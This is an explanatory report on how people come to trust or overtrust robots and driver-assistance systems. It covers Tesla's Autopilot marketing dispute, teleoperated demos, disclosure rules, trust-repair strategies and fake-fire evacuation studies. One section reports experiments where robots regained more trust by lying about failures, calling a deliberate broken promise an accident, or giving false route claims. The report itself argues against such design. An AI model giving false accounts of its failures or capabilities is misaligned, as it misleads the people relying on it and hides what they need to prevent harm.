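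Tesla replied that it had repeatedly told customers to supervise the car. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), the company also argued that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would enable the cars to drive themselves. That argument might matter to someone deciding whether to buy the car, but it doesn't help a driver who wants to know whether she can look away from the road today.

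Administrative law judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence. In a proposed decision after a five-day hearing in July 2025, Cox found both terms misleading and ordered a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted her findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other term to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

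Tesla kept both licences because it stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by the deadline, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026).

Meanwhile, Tesla had sued to reverse the decision. In its February 13 filing, quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla says nobody could buy or use the features "without seeing clear and repeated statements" that they don't make the car autonomous. The company also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV never showed that any Californian was confused. The judge had already ruled that such proof was unnecessary, because the DMV may act to prevent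 deceptive advertising before it harms anyone.

The experiment by Singer and Jenness is relevant to Tesla's defence, though it tested another company's system. It supports Tesla on one point, since nearly everyone who learned about AutonoDrive knew they had to pay attention. But 42% of them also believed the car could do something their training materials said it couldn't. Drivers who are repeatedly warned to supervise the car may therefore learn that they must do so, yet still be wrong about what it will handle. A driver who expects the car to dodge a swerving lorry will be slower to grab the wheel.

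Tesla's customers have had less success than the DMV so far. A group of California buyers sued over a different statement, the claim on Tesla's website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. A district judge let thousands of them sue together, but a federal appeals court reversed this on October 16, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the buyers couldn't show that they had all seen the statement. Customers suing together may have to prove who saw an advertisement, whereas a regulator can judge it by what it is likely to make people believe. The court did not decide whether Tesla's statement was false, and the lawsuit continues.

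Tesla has also changed the name in Europe, where it is seeking approval for the system country by country. In October 2026 its European websites began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April and stressed that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". European and American drivers of similar cars may now start with quite different expectations.

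### Looks that suggest ability

People draw conclusions from a robot's body as well as its name. Pagliarani and colleagues describe how people infer a robot's abilities and personality from its appearance, quickly and mostly automatically. Decades of fiction have taught audiences to associate large eyes and soft features with kindness, and an armoured humanoid shape with competence. In research that Pagliarani and colleagues cite, people trusted cute robot faces more, and one brief encounter with a soft gripper raised people's trust in robots.

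A soft surface may make a robot pleasant to stand beside, and it isn't misleading if the robot's touch really is gentle. But softness alone doesn't limit how hard a motor can push, and large eyes don't help a robot see a glass shelf. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore separate people's beliefs about what a robot can do from how comfortable they feel near it, though they note that the same features influence both. They also want makers to agree on standard signals for abilities and limits, like those used in traffic, so that people could apply what they learn from one robot to the next.

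### When an attentive manner makes up for mistakes

How a robot behaves towards people can affect their trust in its answers. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search for cubes outdoors with a robot dog controlled by a hidden person. Symbols on some cubes helped the students decipher a two-word message. The dog found useful cubes for half the students. For the other half, it found only one useful cube and otherwise missed them or stopped at useless ones.

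The dog's manner also varied. In the attentive version it followed the students as they searched, hopped about when they found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when they didn't. In the other version it kept its distance and didn't react. The researchers told everyone that the robot was still in training and might make mistakes.

Each student then solved nine pattern puzzles after seeing which answer the dog recommended. The dog gave everyone the same recommendations, five of which were wrong. Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog chose its wrong answers about as often as those whose dog had been good at searching. Students whose dog had been both incompetent and inattentive chose them less often, although the difference between the two incompetent dogs was only just significant (p = 0.05). A trust questionnaire showed the same pattern more clearly (p <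 0.001).

In interviews, 68% of the students with the incompetent, attentive dog expressed high trust in it, compared with 30% of those whose incompetent dog had ignored them. One said "it made me feel that I could count on it". Others were impressed that it had sensed where they were and concluded it must be sophisticated. This is a failure of specificity, because following a person around is some evidence of good sensors but no evidence of skill at puzzles.

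Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully at workers to keep their trust despite occasional errors. That would make the workers' trust less well calibrated. The students with the inattentive dog had noticed that it was bad at its job and relied on it less, as a sensible user should. However, the students never answered the puzzles alone first, so some may have made the same mistakes as the dog independently.

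Another experiment seems at first to contradict this one. Yigit Topoglu and colleagues published it in *Science Robotics* in 2026, and some of them also describe it in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). Fifty people talked and made joint decisions with Pepper, a commercial humanoid. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of them and stayed almost motionless with others. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Expressive robots engage people more*, all 50 were men, and a hidden operator followed a script so that both versions used the same words.

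Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions. Later it interrupted people, asked them to repeat themselves, made irrelevant comments and defended its opinions illogically. Whether or not the robot had a friendly, expressive manner, people's trust in it fell and its influence on their decisions dropped by more than half.

Expressiveness mainly changed how people's bodies responded. When the expressive robot made mistakes, people's levels of oxytocin, a hormone linked to social bonding, rose. Those with the highest levels trusted the robot least and took its advice least often, which Topoglu and colleagues interpret as suspicion. The main finding, that people grow especially wary of an expressive robot, rests more on hormones and brain activity than on a larger loss of trust. Nordqvist cautions that the finding doesn't prove people felt betrayed as they would by another person.

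The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Robot dog | Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding cubes, then solving puzzles with right answers | Conversation and matters of opinion, such as what to take to a desert island |
| Errors | Missed or useless cubes, then wrong answers | Interruptions, irrelevant remarks and bad arguments |
| When errors began | In the first task | After two good interactions |
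| Measure of reliance | How often people chose its wrong answers | How often people changed a decision after its advice |
| Participants | 80 students, 57 of them women | 50 men |

The most important difference is probably the kind of error each robot made. The dog searched badly but was never rude, so its attentive manner stayed believable. Pepper's errors were mostly failures of attention, and nodding doesn't make up for interrupting someone. People also expected sensible conversation from Pepper, whereas the students had heard from the start that the dog was a learner. Neither experiment directly tested whether the kind of error matters, which would require a polite Pepper that gave bad advice or a dog that got in the way.

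In a home, mistakes like the dog's are the greater concern. People notice when a robot interrupts them and trust it less, but they may keep trusting a charming robot that sorts their medicine badly.

### Demonstration videos and remote operators

A video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows that it succeeded once. If the robot succeeds in 30% of attempts, a crew that films ten has a 97% chance of getting at least one good take (1 − 0.7¹⁰). A viewer who sees only the best take can't tell this robot from one that never fails. To judge it, she would need to know how many attempts the crew made, whether anyone had arranged the kitchen and whether the footage was sped up.

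Live demonstrations can raise confidence too. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, some drivers learned about the system from a researcher who demonstrated it on the road, while others watched a video or read a booklet. Those who saw the road demonstration found their training the most useful. They also kept their hands off the wheel the most and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system switched off.

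A viewer also needs to know who was controlling the robot. In teleoperation, a person elsewhere sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. A video made this way shows what the robot's body can do, but it doesn't show whether its software could do the same. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt, and said only in a follow-up post that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. Many viewers pointed out a gloved hand at the lower right of the picture, moving in step with the robot's. Anyone who missed both the hand and the second post could easily have thought the robot was working alone.

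1X was more open when it began taking orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. It told buyers of the $20,000 robot that they could schedule a staff member to guide NEO remotely through chores it didn't know. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried the robot before the launch and reported that a remote operator had controlled everything she saw it do in person. Critics objected to letting a stranger look around a customer's home, and to selling a robot based on skills it hadn't learned yet. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, answered that the company needs data from homes to improve the robot. 1X says that operators connect only with the owner's permission, and that owners can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people.

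Even when a company discloses that it uses remote operators, buyers may not know how much of the work those operators do. Suppose a robot finishes 55 of 100 chores alone, a remote worker completes another 40, and 5 fail. The owner sees a 95% success rate, but the robot's own rate is 55%, which is all she would get if the internet connection failed or the company cut its staff. The maker could publish both figures, and the robot could show a light whenever a person is in control. Without that light, an owner who sees the robot handle a crystal decanter under remote control may credit the robot's own skill and leave it unsupervised the next time.

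### Comparing expectations with measured performance

A maker can test a name, a face or a video the same way as any other claim. Pagliarani and colleagues propose asking people to estimate a robot's limits, such as its success rate or how far it can see, and subtracting the measured values from their estimates. They want overestimates and underestimates reported separately.

Suppose a maker shows one group a plain photograph of a robot and another group its launch video, then asks both how often the robot would succeed at three tasks:

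| Task | Expected after photograph | Expected after video | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a mug to the sink | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Putting a wine glass on a shelf | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| Lifting a full 5 kg pot | 40% | 75% | 0% |

The video made expectations more accurate for the mug, but it turned a slight underestimate into an overestimate for the glass and made a bad overestimate for the pot much worse. The maker could keep the mug scene and add one in which the robot refuses the pot. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, surveying about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference fairly reliably, and would be far cheaper than testing the robot itself. The maker should also watch some of these people use the robot, since their expectations may not predict when they step in.

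### What makers must disclose

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it perform worse or cause harm. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, ignoring or overriding its output, and stopping it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

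Both articles cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as deciding who gets emergency care first, and AI in some products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as surgical robots. A robot that tidies shelves is not high-risk just because it runs on AI, and cars fall under separate rules. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

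The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, is more directly relevant to factory arms and warehouse robots. It requires instructions that cover foreseeable misuse and the risks that remain, and it forbids sales literature from contradicting those instructions on health and safety. For example, a brochure could not show a worker leaning into the path of a robot arm if the manual said to keep clear. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and it works with some autonomy, the maker must also, where relevant, design it to communicate what it is about to do in a way its operators understand. The regulation excludes most road vehicles. It also excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, which could include some home robots.

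IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from an international engineering body, covers all autonomous systems, including home robots and cars. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels call for documentation and training, and the higher levels call for a system that can explain what it has just done or would do in a given situation. A buyer could ask a maker which level its robot meets, but would still need to ask how often the robot succeeds at its tasks, because the level only describes how well it explains itself.

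## What the robot should say and do after a failure

When a robot drops a vase, its next actions affect the damage, and whether its owner uses it again depends partly on what it says. Researchers have mostly studied what robots say, but a robot must do several things before an apology is useful.

### Stopping, reporting and handing over

The robot should first prevent further harm, which doesn't always mean stopping immediately. If it has dropped a vase, it can stop where it is to avoid driving over the glass. If it detects a fault while holding a pan of hot oil, it should put the pan down before stopping, and if it is lifting a patient, it should lower them gently. The maker has to work out a safe way to stop for each task in advance.

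Next, the robot should report the failure. In their puzzle experiment, Tabatabaei and colleagues compared three ways for a robot arm to respond to its mistakes. In one, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix any problems. In the third, it named the mistake and apologised, and if it had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, it also corrected the problem.

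When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure. Vague and specific reports did not differ significantly in their effect on trust. When the robot froze for 15 seconds, its response made no significant difference, perhaps because it had already started moving again and nobody needed to do anything.

A vague report probably did well because people could see the puzzle. An owner in another room who hears "something might have gone wrong" has to search the whole kitchen. She can go straight to the mess if the robot says "I dropped a glass beside the sink." Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an experiment in which detailed explanations restored more trust than general acknowledgements.

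The robot should then say what caused the failure, if it knows. The failure detector from Podolinsky and colleagues rarely identified the type of failure correctly on new tasks, so an honest report will often be "The glass fell, and I don't know why."

After that, the robot can either fix the problem or hand it over. In an online study that Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing. Even so, a robot shouldn't sweep up glass it can't see. A robot that hands the problem over should say what it has finished and what is now unsafe, for example: "Six glasses are on the shelf. The seventh is in pieces on the floor."

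The robot should try to restore trust only after the immediate problem is under control. A long apology while a tap is still running onto the floor delays the person who could turn off the tap. Some participants in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly thought that immediate action would be worth more than an apology on a building site.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

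Trust repair is what a robot says or does after a failure to restore trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, describe four usual strategies:

| Strategy | What the robot does | Example after dropping a vase |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses regret | "I'm sorry I dropped the vase." |
| Denial | Rejects the blame and suggests another cause | "I held the vase correctly, so something else must have happened." |
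| Explanation | Gives the reason for the failure | "My gripper was wet, so the vase slipped." |
| Promise | Says it will do better | "I'll hold the next vase properly." |

A robot can combine several elements in one apology. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts, including an explanation, an offer to repair the damage and a promise. Two experiments on apologies may therefore have tested quite different messages, which could be one reason their results conflict.

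Apologies, denials, explanations and promises can all be honest. A robot's denial of fault for dropping a vase is true if a child knocked it out of the gripper. The maker can check an explanation by inspecting the gripper, and a promise by counting later drops. An apology is harder to check, because a robot has no regret to express. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), Esterwood and Robert found that the effects of apologies and denials depended on how much people saw the robot as having a mind.

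### Repeated mistakes

What a robot says after a mistake seems to help much less when it keeps failing. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to all three with just one of the four strategies. No strategy fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well, but not its perceived ability or integrity. Denials were consistently the least effective.

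*When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that the mistakes may have come too quickly for trust to recover between them. Or people may have been right not to forgive the robot. A 400-person experiment in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* shows why. A robot fetched ten boxes in a virtual warehouse, and a person checked each serial number against a screen. The third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. In one version, the robot promised after each mistake to get the right box next time.

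The robot literally kept its promise, because it always got the next box right. But it still got every third box wrong, so its performance hadn't improved. Anyone whose trust had fully recovered after the ninth box would have been ignoring the evidence. The 240 people in the other experiment also had good reason to doubt a robot that had responded to two mistakes and then made a third.

Esterwood concludes in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) that a robot should be sure it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust. This matters most for promises. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing.

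A maker can reduce this risk by having the robot promise only actions it controls. For example, the robot could say "I'll check that my gripper is dry before I lift a glass" instead of "I won't drop anything again," which no robot can guarantee. The robot can keep the first promise, and its owner can see whether it does.

### When to apologise

Two experiments suggest that a robot's apology is more effective just before someone decides whether to trust it again than right after the mistake. For *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner built an online simulation of an office. A robot guided people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and people had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit or take a marked exit about the same distance away.

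During the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had guided them directly earlier, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour. Apologising or promising to do better as soon as people reached the meeting room did not significantly increase the share who followed it. Other people saw a similar message when the robot offered to lead them out, and they followed it about as often as people who had never experienced a detour. The benefit of waiting was statistically significant for promises but not for apologies.

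Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "next time" sounds empty because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" applies to the decision at hand. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment with variations:

| When the robot's message appeared | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| Straight after the detour | 23% |
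| Straight after the detour, with a shorter wait before the alarm | 33% |
| During the emergency, for as long as the robot was in view | 70% |
| During the emergency, for 5 seconds | 68% |
| During the emergency, for 3 seconds | 53% |
| During the emergency, after a shorter wait | 58% |

Shortening the wait made no significant difference, so forgetting doesn't clearly explain why early messages failed. When the researchers asked people to leave the building with no emergency, the timing of the message made no significant difference (42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one). The timing result may therefore not apply to an owner calmly deciding whether to let a robot wash the glasses.

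Excluding participants may also have exaggerated the effect. Of the 558 participants, Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. In the main late version, people who followed the robot could keep reading its message, so they were probably more likely to remember it and stay in the results. But the version that showed the message for only five seconds had nearly the same result, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

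Robinette and colleagues recommend that a robot wait to address its mistake until the next time a person must decide whether to trust it. This may be good advice for an apology, but the owner needs to know about broken glass at once. The robot can report the drop when it happens, and the next time someone asks it to carry a glass, it can say, "Last time I dropped one because my gripper was wet. It is dry now."

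### Errors and deliberate choices

A robot can also cause harm while working as designed. Suppose it breaks a vase because it took a shortcut past a crowded table to finish before the guests arrived. Its sensors and gripper worked, but it gave more priority to finishing on time than the owner would have.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared the two kinds of failure in a simulated military mission. A partner, either a robot or a human soldier, led each of 44 students through an area with hidden explosives. One went off a few metres ahead, without hurting anyone. In one mission the partner explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. The students rated their partner from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after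 it and after the explanation:

| Explanation | Quality | Before | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

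After hearing about the weak sensor, the students thought almost as highly of their partner's benevolence and integrity as they had at the start. They thought their partner was even less benevolent after hearing about the choice than just after the explosion. The results were similar for robot and human partners.

The ratings of benevolence make sense, because the students had learned that their partner would put speed before their safety. The rise in ability after the other explanation is harder to justify, since the sensor was still too weak to find explosives. Some students' comments suggest they blamed the sensor and not the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Ratings may have recovered partly because the mission continued without another explosion. The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it can't separate these causes.

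An honest account of a choice may reduce the owner's trust in the robot somewhat, but it also shows her what she can change. If the robot says, "I took the shortcut to finish before your guests arrived," she can tell it to take the longer route in future. Kox and colleagues similarly say that explanations help people learn a partner's limits and priorities.

### Sad faces and spoken apologies

Robots can also apologise with a facial expression or a tone of voice. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam blocks for a wall and counted the bricks left in storage. After a success it showed a happy face. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance. People rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event:

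| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching blocks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

Most of the recovery was in how friendly and communicative the robot seemed. In the fetching task, ratings of its warmth rose to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even that smaller rise had little basis, because the robot had given no new evidence of skill. Because all participants saw the sad face and heard the apology, the experiment doesn't show how much trust would have recovered without them.

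After one failure, 90% of people would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would after two. Among the five people with the most negative views of robots, trust fell further after the apology in the fetching task. Some of the most sceptical people wanted an explanation they could check instead of a scripted apology. Unlike a sad face, a photograph helps a worker decide what to do next, and the researchers suggest that a robot that has miscounted bricks should show a photograph of them so that the worker can count them too.

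### When a dishonest answer works better

All this assumes that the robot tells the truth, but sometimes it would regain more trust by avoiding the truth. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to use a power-up that froze the other player's spaceship, then used it anyway. It immediately either said that it had hit the wrong button or announced triumphantly that the player was immobilised. At the end of the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

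In the next round, people could freeze the robot's spaceship in return. After an apology, 22% did so, compared with 44% after a denial. Retaliation was highest (60%) against the robot that had celebrated and then denied everything, and lowest (14%) against the robot that said it had pressed the wrong button and apologised. People also reported more trust in that robot than in one that apologised after celebrating.

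A robot that broke a promise on purpose could therefore benefit from calling it an accident. Results from Kox and colleagues also suggest this, because people forgave failures caused by a weak sensor more readily than those caused by a deliberate risk. In one comparison, where the robot had celebrated, people agreed more strongly that it had lied if it then admitted breaking its promise (6.5 out of 7) than if it denied everything (5.05).

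In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Rogers, Webber and Howard studied a robot that had given people false information. In a driving simulation, people had to take a friend to hospital urgently. A robot assistant said it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit, but on arrival they learned that there had been no police. The robot then gave one of five replies. In three, it apologised and admitted the deception, either in plain words, with strong emotion or with an explanation of why it had done it. In the fourth, it said only "I'm sorry", and in the fifth, it did not apologise.

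None of the replies fully restored trust, but the bare "I'm sorry," which didn't admit the deception, restored the most. It probably worked because people expect robots to make mistakes but not to lie, so they could blame the false warning on a faulty sensor. A company that chose its robot's words only to restore trust would therefore choose the reply that hid the lie. Among the replies that admitted the deception, the one with an explanation did best.

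False statements can change behaviour as well as ratings. In the evacuation simulation, people were also much more likely to follow the robot if it said "This exit is closer", although that exit was no closer than the marked one. Robinette and colleagues note that nobody tried to check the robot's claim for themselves. In a real fire, people would have no time to do so.

The evidence is less clear on whether blaming something else helps a robot regain trust. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which a robot repaired trust best by blaming outside factors. But *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites research in which apologies after failures of competence restored more trust if the robot blamed itself.

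One argument for a harmless evasion is that an owner might give up a very good robot because of one trivial mistake, and a comforting falsehood could keep her using it. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a survey in which people approved of a robot that lied about the world to spare someone pain, but not of one that lied about its own capabilities. Respondents usually blamed third parties, such as the developers, for the deception.

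A robot that gives a false account of a failure is usually lying about its own capabilities. It also keeps the owner from learning how to prevent the next failure. If the gripper slips when wet and the robot blames the shelf, the owner may move the shelf and lose another glass. If she discovers the lie, she has reason to doubt the robot's other reports, including its warnings. Sebo and colleagues cite research on people in which a denial that turned out to be false damaged trust more than an apology would have. They urge caution about designing robots to deceive, even though denials and convenient excuses sometimes work.

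### Judging a repair by what people do next

Researchers usually count an attempt to repair trust as successful if trust goes back up. For example, in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a humorous apology restores more trust than an ordinary one after a minor error, and whether people would use the robot again. Humor may make a spilled drink less annoying, but it gives people no reason to expect fewer spills.

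Restoring trust is a reasonable goal when one failure has lowered it too far. Esterwood warns that people may never give a robot the chance to show it has learned from a mistake. Suppose a robot drops a vase after shelving 300 safely. By Laplace's rule, its chance of dropping the next one is about 0.7%, still below the 2.5% at which watching a 200-euro vase becomes worthwhile. Unless the drop revealed a new fault, an owner who stops using the robot is relying on it too little, and she benefits if an apology persuades her to use it again.

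If a new robot drops one of its first three vases, the same rule gives a 40% chance that it will drop the next one. The same apology might raise its owner's trust by as much, but she would be wrong to leave the room. We can't tell the two cases apart from a trust score, because it doesn't include the robot's record.

A stricter test is whether people's later reliance fits the robot's later performance. To apply it, testers need some robots that have improved since the failure and some that haven't. Imagine 200 robots that have each dropped a glass because of a worn gripper pad. Technicians have replaced the pad on 100 of them, which can now carry glasses safely, but the other 100 still can't. The numbers below are invented to show how two kinds of message might compare:

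| What the robots say | Owners who let a repaired robot carry glasses | Owners who let an unrepaired robot carry glasses | Good decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: "I'm sorry. It won't happen again." | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Repaired: "My gripper pad was worn, and a technician has replaced it." Unrepaired: "My gripper pad is worn. Please carry the glasses yourself." | 80 | 15 | 165 |

A good decision here means using a repaired robot or keeping an unrepaired one away from the glasses. The general apology restores more reliance, persuading 160 owners to use their robots again compared with 95 for the specific messages, but it leads to no more good decisions than tossing a coin would.

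The evacuation simulation shows why both kinds of robot are necessary. After its late apology, the robot led people towards a real exit, so following it was not a mistake. But it would have displayed the same apology if it had still been lost. The experiment therefore shows that the apology made people follow the robot, but it doesn't show that the apology helped them judge whether they should.

A maker can run a version of this test after selling the robot. With the owners' permission, it can record whether they let the robot try a task again after each kind of failure and whether the robot succeeds. It can also check whether the robot's statements turn out to be true. If robots in 100 homes say they have fixed a problem and it comes back in 30 of those homes within a month, the maker should stop the robots from saying it is fixed until the repair works.

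## Why people rely on robots they should doubt

People sometimes keep relying on a robot that has just failed, even when it offers no apology, explanation or promise. They may believe it knows more than they do, or they may have stopped watching it because it rarely fails. Researchers have found both, though their experiments don't always agree.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence comes from a fake fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Paul Robinette and colleagues describe in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Their volunteers, mostly students, thought they would just follow a robot to a conference room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it.

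In the main experiment in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot led 26 participants to a conference room. It took 13 of them there efficiently, but with the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While each person sat in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the person opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

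All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong a few minutes earlier. For those 13, the 95% Wilson interval for the share who would follow it is 77% to 100%, so even at the low end, most people would follow it.

The team then tried versions in which the robot did worse. In some, it stopped on the way to the conference room and a researcher said that it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers, and Gizmodo (2016) describes what the six people sent to the dark room did. Together they give these results:

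| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided them well earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Took a detour earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down earlier | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to the dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the last version, the two who obeyed squeezed past a couch to enter the room, and the two who waited stood there until the researchers fetched them. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

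### How much the fake fire shows

In the main experiment, following the robot was not clearly a mistake. The back exit was real, and smoke filled the hallway people had come through. As Gizmodo reasonably points out, someone might have expected the robot to know which exit was safer. Only the dark room was clearly a bad choice, and two of six people going there is too small a sample to show much (the interval runs from 10% to 70%).

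People may also not have realised that they had a choice. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were looking at the robot. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) argue in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that following a robot shows trust only if the person recognises an alternative. By that standard, some of the 26 may not have trusted the robot. A robot that draws people's eyes away from the exit signs could still do harm, whether they trust it or not.

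The researchers raised other objections themselves, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016). Participants might have known they were in no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. Young students may also trust technology more than other people do. Participants did rate the emergency low for realism, although Wagner also found that how confused they felt changed noticeably.

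The hardest objection to rule out is that participants trusted the university rather than the robot. Someone who has signed up for a study can reasonably assume that the researchers won't let a robot lead them into a fire. Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robot, but people often explain their behaviour in whatever terms a survey offers. A better test would be to set off the alarm as people were leaving after the study, and to use a robot that seemed to belong to the building.

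### Online evacuations that found the opposite

The same group got quite different results on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two virtual buildings and choose before each one whether to use a guide robot. In one experiment, a fast exit earned a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, people had to escape a simulated emergency within 60 seconds to "survive".

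The robot led some people straight to the exit, took others on a roundabout route, and took the rest to a corner with no exit and stopped. It performed the same way in the second building, though nobody knew this in advance. The table covers people who had used the robot in the first building:

| What was at stake | Used it again after good guidance | Used it again after bad guidance | Said they trusted it after bad guidance |
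|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Simulated survival | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

One of the 22 trusted the robot *not* to find the exit.

Using the robot again after bad guidance was a poor bet in both experiments. The instructions said that about half of people survived without a robot, and that people typically survived with a good robot but not with a bad one. So the robot was worth using only if it was more likely than not to guide well. Laplace's rule puts that chance at 33% after one bad trip and no good ones.

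Many people used the robot without trusting it when only a dollar was at stake. Of the 42 who went back to it, 20 said they didn't trust it or that trust had nothing to do with their choice, and the most common reason they gave was curiosity. An owner who lets an unreliable robot try the laundry again may also just be curious. When "survival" was at stake, people's use of the robot matched their reported trust more closely, and about half of those who had received bad guidance stopped using it.

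In the smoky hallway, none of the 13 people did. If the two situations were equivalent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. Wagner suspects that simulations fail to capture how visceral a real emergency feels. But people also made the choice under different conditions. Online, they decided before the clock started, after reading what had happened to other people who used a good robot, a bad one or none. In the hallway, they opened a door and found a robot already pointing. Following it was easy, while ignoring it meant looking around and thinking of something else. The results don't show which difference mattered, so neither experiment is a safe guide to how people would behave in a real fire.

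### Deference to apparent authority

Georgia Tech's researchers suggest the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency. It was labeled with a job title and appeared to be in charge. People who defer to authority follow the robot's directions because of its role, even if they doubt its competence.

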